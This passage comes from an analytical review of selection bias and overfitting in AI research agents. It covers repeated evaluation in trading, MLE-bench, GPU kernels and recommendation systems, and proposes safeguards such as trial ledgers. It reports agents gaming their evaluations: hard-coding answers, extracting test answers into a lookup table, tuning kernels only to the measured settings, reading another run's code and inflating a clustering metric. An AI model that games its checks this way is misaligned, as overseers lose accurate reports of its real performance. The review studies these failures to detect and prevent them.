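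Gençay argues that the single certification shows the threshold can discriminate, since it did not reject everything. Luck could also explain that certification. The threshold is the average score of the best of N worthless strategies, so the best of 100 independent ones would exceed it about 44% of the time. If the 100 amount to only seven independent strategies with the same spread, the chance falls to about 4%, or one or two passes in 37 searches. The rule is also looser than the test in Gençay's first study. The strategy that scored 1.69 against an expected 1.21 and later collapsed would have passed the final check.

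The certification also illustrates the problem of parallel agents. The 37 searches ran about 3,500 trials in total, but each search's threshold was based only on its own trials. A reader who picks out the one success should apply a threshold about 40% higher.

The evidence is stronger for the narrower point that a search can be set up to count its own trials and report no winner. The result of 36 in 37 did not change when Gençay recalculated it with variance floors between about 0.12 and 0.19. But this depended on the agent being unable to run a backtest outside the ledger.

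### A ledger with 545 trials

Dehkordi, Parvini and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Fast, Trading Late*, kept a broader ledger while testing whether language models can predict share prices from company news. Claude ran the analysis under their direction. The append-only ledger recorded every choice of news filter, text format, model and baseline, as well as every trading strategy. It held 545 trials when the team evaluated its planned strategies on sealed data from 2026. Exploratory work afterwards raised the total to 1,620.

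With 545 trials and 139 days of test data, the best Sharpe ratio expected from luck alone is 0.26 per day, or about 4.2 per year. With 1,620 trials, it is about 4.6 per year. The highest Sharpe ratio among the main strategies was 1.88 before trading costs. The strategy that came closest to passing had a Sharpe ratio of 1.50 after costs and a deflated Sharpe ratio of 0.024.

The threshold is so high mainly because the test period is short. Over 139 days, the standard error of an annual Sharpe ratio is about 1.35, so the best of just ten worthless strategies would be expected to have a ratio of 2.1, which none of the main strategies reached.

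A count of 545 is also too strict for this test, because most of those trials used earlier data and could not inflate a result on sealed prices. The relevant number is how many strategies Dehkordi and colleagues tried on the sealed data. Their main results cover ten strategies based on language models, which would put the threshold at about 2.1. A complete ledger therefore needs to record which data each trial used.

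Most of the entries were not Sharpe ratios, so Dehkordi and colleagues could not calculate V from the spread of past results and used the length of the test period instead. Adding mediocre strategies to the ledger therefore cannot lower their threshold, which is one advantage it has over Gençay's.

Even this ledger left out some knowledge from earlier work. Five of the researchers had previously studied how share prices react to news, using data that included early 2026. They disclosed that they had seen the overall results before designing the new test, but no number of trials represents what they learned.

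### Logs that could settle the question

The dispute over trial counts is about whether longer searches produce more inflated results in practice. Settling it would take complete logs from several laboratories, each paired with a score on sealed data. The logs would have to include failed and unpublished searches, because leaving them out would add another selection bias.

*Scientist World* (2026) shows how to produce pairs of visible and hidden scores. Its agents can use a visible evaluator as often as they like while developing a method. The system creates the hidden test only after locking the method's files, and every finished run gets both scores. *The Resolution Hypothesis* (2026) shows why a log should also save the candidates themselves. It re-evaluated every version from 16 searches for better AI agents, using eight attempts per task instead of one, and apparent gains of 6.9 to 9.0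 points shrank to between +0.4 and −3.2. The re-evaluation used the same tasks as the searches, so it reduces the effect of luck in individual attempts but cannot detect overfitting to the tasks.

Paired records could help distinguish the competing views. If Bailey and colleagues are right that the number of trials is decisive, the difference between the visible and sealed scores should grow with K(N), after adjusting for similarity between trials. If reuse is mostly harmless, the difference should stay small even in long searches. If the main problems are access to test data and selective reporting, large differences should occur mainly where the log shows that the agent read test data or left out results.

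The number of searches needed is modest. Suppose the classifiers are 80% accurate, the evaluation set has 10,000 cases, each search has another 10,000 sealed cases, and the correlation between trials is 0.75. Selection should then inflate the best score by about 0.3 points after 10 trials and 0.65 points after 1,000. For a single search, the measured difference between the evaluation and sealed scores has a standard error of about half a point, so with about 20 searches of each length, the predicted difference in inflation between the two lengths would be about two standard errors. Much smaller evaluation sets would make the effect easier to see, because selection bias grows along with the noise.

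## Are agents' gains large compared with the noise?

Repeated testing can find mostly real improvements in machine learning and mostly luck in finance, so researchers in both fields can be right about it. Real differences were large compared with the noise in the 2019 benchmark studies, but they are not for a typical trading strategy.

### The share of a gain that is real

Suppose the true gains of an agent's candidates over the current system follow a normal distribution around zero with standard deviation τ. Each measurement adds an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation σ. The share of a measured gain that one should expect to be real is then

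τ² / (τ² + σ²)

If real gains and noise are independent, the measured gains have variance τ² + σ², where τ² is the variance of the real gains and σ² is the variance of the noise. When τ and σ are equal, a candidate that measures 2 points better is really 1 point better on average.

When two programs run on the same n cases and disagree on a share d of them, σ is approximately √(d/n). With 5% disagreement on 10,000 cases, σ is about 0.22 percentage points. For a Sharpe ratio measured over five years, σ is 1/√5, or 0.45. The values of τ in the table are assumptions, chosen to illustrate large and small gains.

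| Measurement | σ | Assumed τ | Share of gain that is real | Best of 100 candidates: measured gain | Real part of that gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, large gains | 0.22 points | 1 point | 95% | 2.59 points | 2.47 points |
| Accuracy, small gains | 0.22 points | 0.1 points | 17% | 0.62 points | 0.10 points |
| Five-year Sharpe ratio | 0.45 | 0.3 | 31% | 1.36 | 0.42 |

The last two columns assume that the 100 candidates are independent. Luck adds 0.5 points to the winner's score when the gains are small but only 0.1 when they are large, because a candidate that is really much better usually wins without luck. Large real differences between candidates, as well as short descriptions, may therefore help explain why Bertran and colleagues found so little overfitting in the agents they tested.

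The formula does not contain the number of trials. Testing more candidates raises the winner's measured gain, but the real and lucky parts grow in the same proportion. A researcher still needs a complete record of the trials, because the obvious way to estimate τ is from the spread of all the candidates' scores. The formula therefore conflicts less than it seems to with Bailey and colleagues' case for counting trials. The deflated Sharpe ratio avoids the need to estimate τ by calculating how good the winner would look if τ were zero.

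A single search can move from the first row of the table to the second, because τ falls once the agent has found the easy improvements, while the evaluation set stays the same size. A small edit may also change fewer answers, which lowers σ. If the two programs disagree on only 0.5% of cases, σ is 0.07 points, and the real share at τ = 0.1 is 67% instead of 17%. Such low disagreement is plausible only for edits that leave the trained model mostly unchanged, such as a new rule for processing its answers. An edit that requires retraining also adds seed noise. If seeds alone move each program's accuracy by 0.2 points, the real share in the second row drops from 17% to 7%, and adding test cases doesn't reduce seed noise.

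### Nine to thirteen points on MLE-bench

The clearest dispute about how far noise reduces research agents' performance concerns MLE-bench, a benchmark OpenAI built from 75 past Kaggle competitions. An agent writes and trains machine learning programs, submits predictions for a hidden test set, and earns a bronze, silver or gold medal if it would have placed high enough among the human contestants.

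Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025), in *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning*, ran several agents on 22 of the competitions, with 24 hours and one graphics processor per run. In the main comparison, the agents used DeepSeek's R1 model, with 20 runs per competition. Each candidate program estimated its own accuracy by five-fold cross-validation, which trains a model five times, scoring it each time on a different fifth of the data. At the end of each run, the agent submitted the program with the highest validation score.

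Toledo and colleagues then asked how the agents would have done if they could have seen the test scores. Using test scores only to choose the final submission raised the medal rate by 9 to 11.6 percentage points, although the paper's introduction and conclusion give the range as 9 to 13. Using them to guide the whole search as well raised it by 9.4 to 16.6 points, depending on the search method. For two of the four agents, choosing the final submission by test score was enough to get the full gain, and for the other two it gave more than 60% of it. Most of the loss therefore came from agents failing to submit a better program they had already found.

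The comparison overstates the harm from what Toledo and colleagues call "systematic overfitting", because choosing the highest test score also selects for luck on the test set. Among the hundred equal classifiers from the first section, the one with the best validation score would get 80% on the test set on average, and the one with the best test score would get about 81%. If a medal required 80.5%, choosing by test score would nearly always win it, even though no classifier was better than any other. The 9 to 13 points are therefore an upper limit on what a better way of choosing among the same programs could have gained.

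Changes over time are harder to explain as noise. As one agent's search continued, the medal rate estimated from its validation scores kept rising, while its actual medal rate levelled off and then fell slightly. Toledo and colleagues also ran agents for 90 hours. One agent's medal rate peaked at about 53% and then declined, and another's started to decline after about 50 hours.

Noise can also cause a decline if most changes do harm, so a decline alone doesn't show that the search fitted its programs to the validation data. If τ is 0.1 points, as in the second row of the table, and the average candidate is 0.1 points worse than the current system, then a candidate that measures 0.5 points better is on average no better than the current system. A loop that promoted every measured gain would lose about 0.06 points per promotion, even if it compared each candidate on fresh cases.

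### Fixing and hiding the split

Largely the same team tested the noise explanation the following year. Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026), in *AIRA2*, changed how their agent scored its candidates:

1. They divided the labelled data once, at random, into 80% for training, 10% for guiding the search and 10% for the final choice. Every candidate in every run used the same division.
2. A separate program scored each candidate on the search set. The agent saw the score but not the answers.
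3. After the search ended, the system chose its submission by the scores on the last 10%, which had played no part in the search.

They ran this system on 30 competitions for 72 hours each, with three runs per competition, eight graphics processors and Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro. For comparison, they ran a version in which agents reported their own scores on data splits they had made themselves. The results are percentile ranks, the percentage of human entries that the agent's submission beat.

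| Scoring | After 3 hours | After 24 hours | After 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, hidden splits | 59.9 | 71.8 | 76.0 |
| Agents' own splits and scores | 43.4 | 56.8 | 56.3 |
| Difference | 16.5 | 15.0 | 19.7 |

Each rank has a standard error of about 4 points, so the differences are between roughly 2.7 and 3.6 standard errors. (The paper's text credits the new scoring with 13.0 points at 24 hours and 18.4 at 72, which does not match its own table.)

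Hambardzumyan and colleagues conclude that evaluation noise, not memorisation of the data, caused the earlier decline. They argue mainly that if the search had fitted its programs to the search set, choosing by search-set scores should have produced progressively worse submissions. Instead, submissions chosen this way kept improving and were nearly as good as those chosen on the unseen 10%. Choosing by test score would have added only about 4 more percentile points. They add that true overfitting may still become a problem as agents get more computing power.

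The timing also fits their explanation. Overfitting from reusing the evaluation set should build up gradually, but the agents that scored themselves were already 16.5 points behind after three hours. After that, the difference changed by less than its standard error.

The experiment is less convincing as an explanation of the decline, because it barely reproduced one. Between 24 and 72 hours, the self-scoring agents lost 0.5 percentile points, far less than the standard error, and their medal rate rose from 46.5% to 47.5%. The extra 48 hours of search were wasted, but this experiment doesn't show that they did harm.

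### Picking a lucky split is selection bias

Noise and overfitting are compatible explanations, because noise in the splits biases the result through selection. If every candidate is scored on its own random split, some get easier cases than others, and the agent tends to submit one of those. This is the same selection bias as with the hundred classifiers. Hambardzumyan and colleagues found evidence against adaptive reuse, not against this selection bias.

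Scoring all candidates on the same split makes comparisons less noisy because they all face the same easy and hard cases. Suppose two programs are about 80% accurate and each is scored on 1,000 cases. The standard error of the measured difference is 1.8 points if they are scored on separate random splits, but 0.7 points if they are scored on the same cases and disagree on 5% of them. If τ is 1 point, this raises the share of a measured gain that is real from 24% to 67% without any additional data. The benefit is smaller for agents that use five-fold cross-validation, since they score the same cases however the data is divided into folds.

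Faulty scoring can do more damage than an easy split. Hambardzumyan and colleagues describe a program for predicting which of two chatbot answers people prefer. The program stored the correct outcomes as words but set the scoring function to look for numbers. The function found no matches and returned an error of 0.0, a perfect score, whatever the program predicted. A search that accepts this score without a check will keep the program as its best candidate indefinitely.

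Bugs of this kind make long searches riskier. If one candidate in 500 had such a bug, the chance of encountering at least one would be 18% after 100 candidates and 75% after 700. As with leaked data, correcting for the number of trials would not help.

The medal rates suggest that such failures may account for much of the difference. After 24 hours, the fixed splits improved the average percentile by 15 points but the share of gold medals by only 1.5 points (32.2% against 30.7%). Slightly lucky splits should lose an agent some gold medals, whereas a broken score can turn a good run into a very bad submission and lower the average percentile. This is weak evidence, because the standard error on the difference in gold medals is about 7 points.

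The experiment cannot separate these causes, because the new scoring fixed the splits, hid the answers and removed the scoring code from the agents' control at the same time. Only the use of a separate set for the final choice was tested on its own, and it made little difference.

A large gain can also be invalid. Hambardzumyan and colleagues ran their system on AIRS-Bench, a set of 20 machine learning research tasks, and it beat the best published result on 11. They checked the code by hand and found problems with five of those 11 results. On a task about financial reports, the agent had downloaded the original dataset, extracted the test answers and built a lookup table. It scored a perfect 1.0, compared with a published best of 0.78. The formula for the real share would count almost all of that gain as real, because it accounts only for random error. They found no problems with the other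 six results, which included improvements of 8% to 29% in predicting properties of molecules, from models the agent had trained from scratch.

### How much agents lose by choosing badly

*How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé, 2026) measured the loss at the final step for newer agents under several harnesses, the outer programs that determine what a language model tries next. The open-weight model GLM 5.2 had 24 hours for each of 29 MLE-bench competitions. The loss was measured as the selection gap, which is the difference in percentile between the submission with the best test score and the one with the best validation score.

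| How the agent searched | Chosen submission | Best submission | Selection gap (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One continuous session | 69.3 | 71.2 | 1.9 (0.8 to 3.2) |
| Always extending the latest program | 64.7 | 66.9 | 2.2 (1.4 to 2.9) |
| Always extending the top-scoring program | 66.2 | 69.0 | 2.8 (1.0 to 5.1) |
| Balancing high scores against less explored programs | 66.9 | 70.9 | 4.0 (2.5 to 5.4) |
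| Independent sessions | 64.2 | 71.0 | 6.8 (4.3 to 9.6) |

The independent sessions had the largest gap, but none of them could learn from another's scores, so adaptive reuse between sessions cannot explain it. Each session designed its own validation split, and Brilliantov and colleagues suggest that this made the scores not comparable across sessions. A single continuous session can use the same split throughout. If they are right, the gap should grow with the number of different validation methods rather than the number of submissions, but they did not test this. Independent sessions may also produce more varied programs, which could put the best test score further above the others.

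The way a system chooses its submission can change its ranking. When Brilliantov and colleagues compared five systems on 30 competitions, again with GLM 5.2, MLEvolve ranked fourth when scored on the submissions it chose (54.3) but second when scored on its best candidates (64.9). MLEvolve relies on validation scores that a language model reads from each program's output. AiScientist, which compares its candidates under its own validation procedure before submitting, scored only one point lower with its chosen submissions than with its best candidates (61.4 against 62.4).

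On 14 harder competitions, running three independent sessions in parallel improved the best submission from 69.3 to 71.8, but the chosen submission only from 66.5 to 67.8. The intervals overlap in both comparisons.

Brilliantov and colleagues also tried three remedies for independent sessions, with 12 hours per competition:

| Remedy | Chosen submission | Best submission | Selection gap (95% interval) |
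|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.6 | 68.0 | 5.4 (3.7 to 7.4) |
| Strict validation instructions | 63.7 | 67.6 | 3.8 (0.9 to 7.3) |
| Fixed, hidden validation split | 61.6 | 66.0 | 4.5 (2.4 to 5.9) |
| Shared starting program and split | 61.2 | 63.3 | 2.0 (1.1 to 2.9) |

Starting every session from the same simple program reduced the selection gap most, but only because the best submissions got worse while the chosen ones did not improve. A small gap is therefore a poor goal by itself, since an agent that produced only one program would have no gap.

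The hidden split resembles the one in AIRA2 but helped much less. It reduced the gap by about one point, less than one standard error, and the chosen submissions were slightly worse, perhaps because less data was left for training. The difference may be because AIRA2's search builds new programs on the highest scorers, so a false score can misdirect the rest of the search, whereas in independent sessions the scores affect only the final choice. GLM 5.2 may also have made fewer scoring errors when it evaluated its own work. Brilliantov and colleagues say that their statistical power is too low for strong conclusions about the remedies.

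### Too few runs to tell

The noise that misleads agents also affects comparisons between them. Toledo and colleagues found that rankings of agents can change substantially when each has only a few runs per competition. Under MLE-bench's guidelines, each agent should have at least three runs, while Toledo and colleagues recommend at least ten and preferably 20. They prefer ten runs on 22 of the competitions to three runs on all 75 if a laboratory lacks the resources to do ten on all of them.

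In their own results, better instructions for writing and improving programs raised a greedy agent's medal rate from 39.8% to 45.5%, a gain of 5.7 points. With 20 runs on each of 22 competitions, the standard error of such a difference is at most about 3.4 points. With only three runs per competition, it could be as high as 8.7 points, which is larger than the gain.

AIRA2's comparison nevertheless used three runs per competition. That was enough to detect a difference of 15 percentile points, but not to tell whether performance without the fixed splits fell slightly, stayed flat or rose slightly between 24 and 72 hours.

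Brilliantov and colleagues note that published studies rarely use more than three runs, and that the gap between leading systems can be smaller than the variation between runs of the same system. They reduce the noise by comparing methods within each competition, so that differences in difficulty cancel out. Even so, they found no significant difference between any two of the four search strategies that used separate sessions. The largest difference was 2.7 percentile points, with an interval from −1.4 to 6.6, which implies a standard error of about 2. If we again assume that true differences between search strategies have a standard deviation of 2 points, only about half of a measured advantage is real on average.

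### Measuring gains as a search gets longer

With a complete log, researchers could estimate τ instead of assuming it. Subtracting σ² from the variance of the measured gains gives an estimate of τ². Suppose σ is 0.22 points and the measured gains in an agent's first 100 trials have a standard deviation of 1 point. About 95% of the variance then comes from real differences in gains. If the standard deviation falls to 0.25 points by trials 901 to 1,000, that share drops to about 20%. Reporting σ and the standard deviation of the measured gains for each block of trials would show whether a search had reached the point where it mostly selects noise.

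Gains do appear to shrink over time. With the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro, AIRA2 rose by 9.8 percentile points between hours 3 and 24, but by only 1.6 points in the following 48 hours. Part of this slowdown comes from the percentile scale, since each further point means beating stronger contestants. Hambardzumyan and colleagues don't report the size and error of individual gains, so we can't tell from the slowdown alone what share of the later gains was real.

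Estimating σ properly requires retraining the same program with new seeds, and detecting small gains takes many runs. If a program's accuracy has a standard deviation of 0.2 points across seeds, a researcher needs about 32 runs each of the old and new versions before a true gain of 0.1 points is two standard errors above zero, even with unlimited test cases. For a gain of 1 point, one run of each is enough.

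Another experiment could separate the effect of noisy splits from that of adaptive reuse. Researchers would take all the programs from a search in which agents scored their own work, rescore them on one common hidden split, and choose again. If the new choice did as well on the test set as AIRA2's submissions, the search had produced good programs that weren't chosen because the original scores were unreliable. If it still did much worse, those scores had also steered the search toward worse programs.

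## Do agents' gains survive on cases they could not see?

The hidden splits in AIRA2 kept agents from reading the answers, but they came from the same data as the cases used to guide the search. Other studies from 2026 tested agents' programs on new recordings from the same app, on problem settings the search never used, on a different benchmark, and on live users. The final programs usually beat the ones they started from, but often by a smaller margin than during the search, and memorised answers were only one reason for the smaller gains.

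### Memorised verses

Askarbekuly and colleagues run a Telegram bot that helps people memorise the Quran. The agents' program had to recognise verses (the task described in the first section), split each transcript by verse, and reject recordings that are not recitation. The score is the sum of the error rates on these three tasks, so 0 is perfect. Claude Code and Codex each had three runs, with a limit of 30 experiments or one hour per run. Every run started from a program that rejects everything, which scores 2.

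In the first study, where only Codex hard-coded verse numbers, the agents optimised their score on all 258 recordings. Codex averaged 0.007 and Claude Code 0.078 (lower is better). All six runs settled on the same general method, which finds the likely chapter from short word sequences and then aligns the transcript with the chapter's text. After 13 experiments, by which time every Claude run had stopped, Codex's lead was much smaller (0.026–0.044 against 0.062–0.088). The instructions did not forbid special cases, and Codex gained the rest of its lead in later experiments by writing them for many of the remaining errors.

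Askarbekuly and colleagues then made four changes:

1. They set aside 107 recordings for a final test and let the agents optimise only on the other 151.
2. They removed the correct verses from the failure reports.
3. They told both agents about the held-out recordings and warned them that memorised answers would not help there.
4. They gave each run a fresh copy of the project, with no trace of other runs. In an early attempt, a Codex run had read another agent's unfinished program through the shared version history.

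They also preregistered their predictions that Codex's score would worsen much more than Claude's on the held-out recordings and that Codex's lead would shrink or reverse.

| Run | Experiments | Score on visible recordings | Score on held-out recordings | Held-out score without rejection errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | 12 | 0.044 | 0.080 | 0.080 |
| Claude 2 | 7 | 0.098 | 0.153 | 0.153 |
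| Claude 3 | 8 | 0.066 | 0.131 | 0.131 |
| Codex 1 | 20 | 0.008 | 0.087 | 0.087 |
| Codex 2 | 8 | 0.045 | 0.588 | 0.088 |
| Codex 3 | 22 | 0.008 | 0.079 | 0.079 |

Codex no longer hard-coded any verse numbers, and its general method transferred better than Claude's. It averaged 0.085 on identifying and dividing the verses in the held-out recordings, compared with 0.121 for Claude (lower is better). Askarbekuly and colleagues had expected the opposite after the first study. But with three runs each, the difference is only about 1.7 standard errors, and the best Claude run nearly tied with the best Codex run.

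The full held-out scores favour Claude (0.121 against 0.251 for Codex) because of a single recording. Only two held-out recordings are not recitation, and one Codex run failed to reject one of them, incurring a 0.5 penalty. That mistake also largely explains why Codex appeared to lose much more than Claude, as predicted. Codex's average optimism gap was 0.231, compared with 0.052 for Claude, but it falls to 0.065 without the missed rejection.

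Codex's three runs did about equally well on the held-out recordings, apart from the missed rejection, even though two of them searched longer and got better visible scores. Those two ran 20 or more experiments each and reached 0.008, while the second run stopped after 8 with a score of 0.045.

The true gaps may be larger than these numbers, because the held-out recordings seem to be easier. In an extra set of runs, a collaborator used the coding tool Cursor, which did only five to nine experiments per run. All three of its programs did better on the held-out recordings than on the visible ones, by 0.06 to 0.08, which overfitting cannot explain.

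The experiment does not show which of the four changes stopped the memorisation. The paper's conclusion credits "one paragraph of disclosure", but its analysis notes that two of the other changes made memorising useless. Storing answers to the visible recordings does not help an agent on held-out ones, and the agent has less to store when the failure reports omit the correct verses. Separating these effects would require testing the changes one at a time.

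### Kernels tuned to the settings they were measured on

The held-out recordings resembled the visible ones. Gallego (2026), in *Gaming Without an Attacker*, tested what happens when the held-out case differs in a specific way. Three language models (Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5) tried to speed up kernels, small programs that run on a graphics processor, for 22 tasks in scientific computing and cryptography. Each search went as follows:

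1. The model proposed a new version of the kernel.
2. A test program checked its results and timed it on a few settings, usually three, such as different problem sizes.
3. The loop kept the new version if its score improved, and the model saw the detailed timings.
4. After 10 to 15 rounds, Gallego ran the final kernel once on a held-out setting, such as a new size or a different distribution of the data.

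The task descriptions asked for kernels that work on any setting, and nobody told the models to exploit the test.

Of 65 searches, 53 produced a kernel at least 5% faster than the original on the measured settings. On the held-out setting, 37 of these kept a clear speedup, four were about as fast as the original, ten were slower, and two gave wrong results. So 16 of the 53, or 30%, did not keep a clear speedup, with a 95% interval of roughly 20% to 44%.

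| Reason for failure on the held-out setting | Kernels | Gallego's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Optimised for the measured settings, with other settings neglected | 9 | Gaming |
| Wrong results in a part of the code that the search never ran | 2 | Gaming |
| A method that suited the measured sizes or data | 3 | Ordinary overfitting |
| No room for a speedup, because the hardware was already at its limit | 2 | Benign |

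By this count, gaming spoiled 11 of the 53 improvements, or 21%. But gaming and overfitting can be hard to tell apart. One kernel in the first row ran at about a third of the original's speed on the held-out setting, but it contained no special case for the measured settings, and the model's reasoning never mentioned the held-out one. A language model assigned the grades, and a second grader that had not seen them agreed on 15 of 21 kernels.

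The 30% also excludes four kernels that passed because the task descriptions revealed the held-out setting and the model wrote code specifically for it. Gallego repeated the three affected tasks with and without the disclosure. Without it, the models stopped writing such code, and in one case a 2.3-fold speedup on the held-out setting became a 32% loss of speed. But about as many kernels passed without the disclosure (eight of nine) as with it (seven of nine), so most passes did not depend on it.

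Luck explains very little here. Each search had at most 15 trials, and for tasks limited by computing speed, repeated timings of one kernel varied by less than 1%, so correcting for the number of trials would have changed almost nothing. Restricting the feedback would not have been enough either, because three settings are too few. Gallego calculates that guaranteeing the final score to within a tenth of its range would take about 530 randomly drawn settings, even if the model learned only one bit in each of ten rounds.

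The study used one type of chip and one search per task and model, so the exact rate could change on a rerun. When Gallego repeated three of the searches, one improvement did not recur. Another was again about 11% slower than the original on the held-out setting, but for a different reason.

### Validation leaders that did not lead the test

*VibeTraining-Bench* (Peng, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on larger research projects. Six agents each had 16 or 24 hours and eight graphics processors to improve a system built on a small language model, Qwen3.5-9B-Base. They could change the model's training data and method and, on two of the five tasks, the software that runs it. They could request validation scores as often as time allowed, but the test tasks stayed in a separate grading system that scored only the final submission.

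The gains survived on average. Across the five tasks, the starting systems scored 22.7% on the test, and the agents' systems scored between 31.0% and 38.3%. But the agent with the highest validation score often did not have the highest test score. GPT-6 Astra ranked first on validation in three tasks and tied for first in a fourth, but it ranked first on the test in only one of the five.

The patterns differ greatly between the two software tasks. Peng and colleagues randomly split SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, into 150 validation and 350 test tasks. For Terminal-Bench, which tests work on a computer's command line, they used 50 tasks from a different benchmark for validation.

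| Agent | Terminal-Bench, validation | Terminal-Bench, test | SWE-bench, validation | SWE-bench, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 26% | 13.5% | 45% | 53.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 24% | 22.4% | 42% | 51.7% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 18% | 17.9% | 39% | 48.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 24% | 13.5% | 38% (60 tasks) | 41.4% |
| GLM 5.2 | 16% | 10.1% | 35% | 40.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 24% | 8.9% | 31% | 42.9% |

On SWE-bench Verified, the top three agents finished in the same order on the validation and test sets. Every agent scored higher on the test set, perhaps because the random split put easier tasks there. There is no sign that repeated validation inflated the scores by much.

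On Terminal-Bench, three agents had the same validation score of 24%, but their test scores ranged from 8.9% to 22.4%, and the lowest was no better than the starting system's. Chance accounts for part of this. GPT-6 Astra led on validation by one task out of 50, or 2 points, while each score had a standard error of about 6 points. The test set is also small. If it has 89 tasks, as the published scores imply, even Kimi K3's 9-point lead over GPT-6 Astra is only about 1.5 standard errors.

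The different source of the validation tasks may also matter, since a change that helps on one set of command-line problems may not help on another. Terminal-Bench had both fewer validation tasks and a different source, so the two effects cannot be separated. Each agent also had only one run per task. These results are a reason to distrust small leads on small validation sets, but they do not show that the agents overfitted by using the validation set repeatedly.

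### From offline scores to live users

Companies can test an agent's final system on what people do after the search ends. *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (Chandran, Kim and colleagues, 2026), the longest published account of Karpathy's loop inside a company, does not include this test. It covers more than 220 experiments run over twelve weeks at Amazon on two systems for recommending books.

The first system looks for books similar to one a customer has bought. Its score is how often the customer's next purchase is among the six closest matches. A version that engineers had tuned for four weeks scored 3.79%, and the agent's best version scored 6.90%, which is 1.82 times as high. But the agent's version scored 6.90% only on the best of 11 evaluation dates. Its average was 6.18%, or 1.63 times the engineers' score. Reporting the best date is another form of selection bias, even though the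 program was the same on every date.

The second system arranges books in a hierarchy of groups, and its score rises when the books in a group are more alike. The agent raised the score by making the groups smaller, until many of the lowest-level groups held a single book and the hierarchy was useless for browsing. The agent could not edit the scoring code, and held-out books would not have exposed the problem, because tiny groups would score well on them too. The engineers limited the hierarchy and added other measures, but in 15 runs the agent never met all three of their targets at once.

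Chandran and colleagues had not checked either score against customers' behaviour when they published in September 2026. Live pilots of both systems were under way, so it is not yet known whether Amazon's gains hold up in use.

In *MLE Agents*, a Meta paper, Li, Liang and Raj (2026) let agents modify the model that ranks suggested searches on a large platform. In 31 days the agents completed 1,097 trials and accepted 325 changes, which reduced the prediction error on fixed evaluation sets by 3.4%. In a randomised test on live users that lasted more than a week, people with the new model made 0.23% more searches (95% interval 0.08% to 0.38%). The new model also made the page load more slowly, which the agents' score did not take into account.

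The live test supports the final model, but not each of the 325 changes. To be accepted, a change had to beat a rerun of the current model by 0.0005, a threshold Li and colleagues set from the average difference between such reruns. If they averaged the absolute differences and the noise is normal, a change with no effect would pass about one time in five, and 1,097 such changes would produce about 230 acceptances. Many candidates were probably harmful and passed less often, so the number of false acceptances was likely lower. Li and colleagues describe the acceptances as search decisions.

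The first version of their agents optimized a score based only on clicks. This score gave too much weight to searches whose outcome was easy to predict, and offline gains on it did not reliably carry over to live use. The engineers then chose a new score that had matched live results better in past experiments. Li and colleagues warn that even with the new score, some offline winners have no effect online.

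*Self-Evolving Recommendation System* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results from live tests of nine changes that agents made to YouTube's recommendation models. Eight significantly improved results on the part of YouTube where they ran, but only six improved results across YouTube as a whole, by 0.03% to 0.08%. Two of the other three were meant mainly to speed up training. The third improved results on its part of YouTube by 0.12% but not across the whole site, so it may have drawn viewers away from other parts.

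Wang and colleagues do not report how many other candidates failed in live tests, so we can't tell from the nine how often an offline gain carries over to live traffic. One of the nine had no offline score because the agent tuned it entirely on live results. *RecEvolve*, another 2026 system for improving recommendation models, also produced candidates that did better in live traffic.

### When held-out cases resemble the search cases

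Hiding the answers stops an agent from storing them, which is the easiest way to cheat. An agent that sees only scores can still pick a candidate that scored well by luck, and so can the people who choose among its final programs. Askarbekuly and colleagues deployed Codex's third program after comparing held-out scores. It beat the best Claude program by 0.0003, so the choice between those two was nearly random.

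The new program's advantage over the old hand-built one is far too large to be luck, although the published comparison exaggerates it. On the held-out recordings, the old program scored 0.760 and the new one 0.079 (lower is better), nearly a tenfold difference. But a single missed rejection accounts for 0.5 of the old program's score. Without it, the old program would score 0.26, about three times as high as the new one.

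Held-out cases can also be too much like the search cases. Askarbekuly and colleagues split their data by recording rather than by person, so the same learner could appear in both the visible and held-out sets. The visible recordings came from only nine learners, and all the transcripts came from one speech-recognition service. A program that had adapted to those nine learners' habits or that service's typical errors could do well on the held-out recordings and worse for new users.

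Two sealed sets can separate these problems, one sampled at random from the same source as the search cases and the other taken from later, real use. Suppose a program scores 90% on the search cases, 88% on the first sealed set and 80% on the second, with enough cases to make sampling error negligible. Luck and memorisation then account for 2 points of the 10-point drop, and the difference between the search cases and real use accounts for the other 8. Correcting for the number of trials could remove at most those 2 points.

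## Which safeguards could be required

Journals, regulators and laboratories could make the checks that researchers now run voluntarily a condition of publishing a result, deploying a program or selling a strategy. Six requirements would address most errors caused by luck, access to answers and selective reporting.

A hypothetical run shows what a reader would learn from each safeguard. An agent carries out 200 experiments on a program that answers yes/no questions about insurance claims. On an evaluation set of 10,000 cases, the final program is 1.2 percentage points more accurate than the starting one. On a sealed set of another 10,000 cases, the gain is 0.6 points. The two programs disagree on 5% of cases in each set. Of the 500 disagreements in the sealed set, the new program is correct on 280 and the old one on 220. The standard error of the gain is √(0.05/10,000), or 0.22 points, so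 the 95% confidence interval for the sealed gain is 0.6 ± 0.44 points.

### A complete, replayable trial ledger

A ledger stops an agent, or the people running it, from leaving failed experiments out of the count. Here it would have 200 entries, each opened before its experiment began and recording the code, settings, seed, data and score.

Storing all this costs little. Rerunning all 200 experiments would double the computing bill, but an auditor rarely needs to do that. She can first recalculate every promotion from the saved scores, as Gençay did for the trading searches, to check whether the search's rules were followed. She can then rerun a random sample of experiments to check whether the scores are true. If one entry in ten is false, a sample of 20 has an 88% chance of including at least one false entry.

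Missing ledger entries are harder to find than false ones, but comparing the ledger with the bill for computing time can reveal them. If each experiment takes five minutes on one graphics processor, 200 recorded experiments should take about 17 hours, so a bill for 40 hours may mean that some were left out. The comparison won't detect extra trials run on another computer with a copy of the evaluation data. An agent can also pad a complete ledger with mediocre trials to reduce the spread of results and lower a threshold that depends on it.

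A reader of the invented run can see from the ledger that the 1.2 points came out of 200 attempts, and which changes the agent kept and when. Similar records made the automated auditor in *The More You Automate, the Less You See* more accurate.

### Scoring outside the agent's reach

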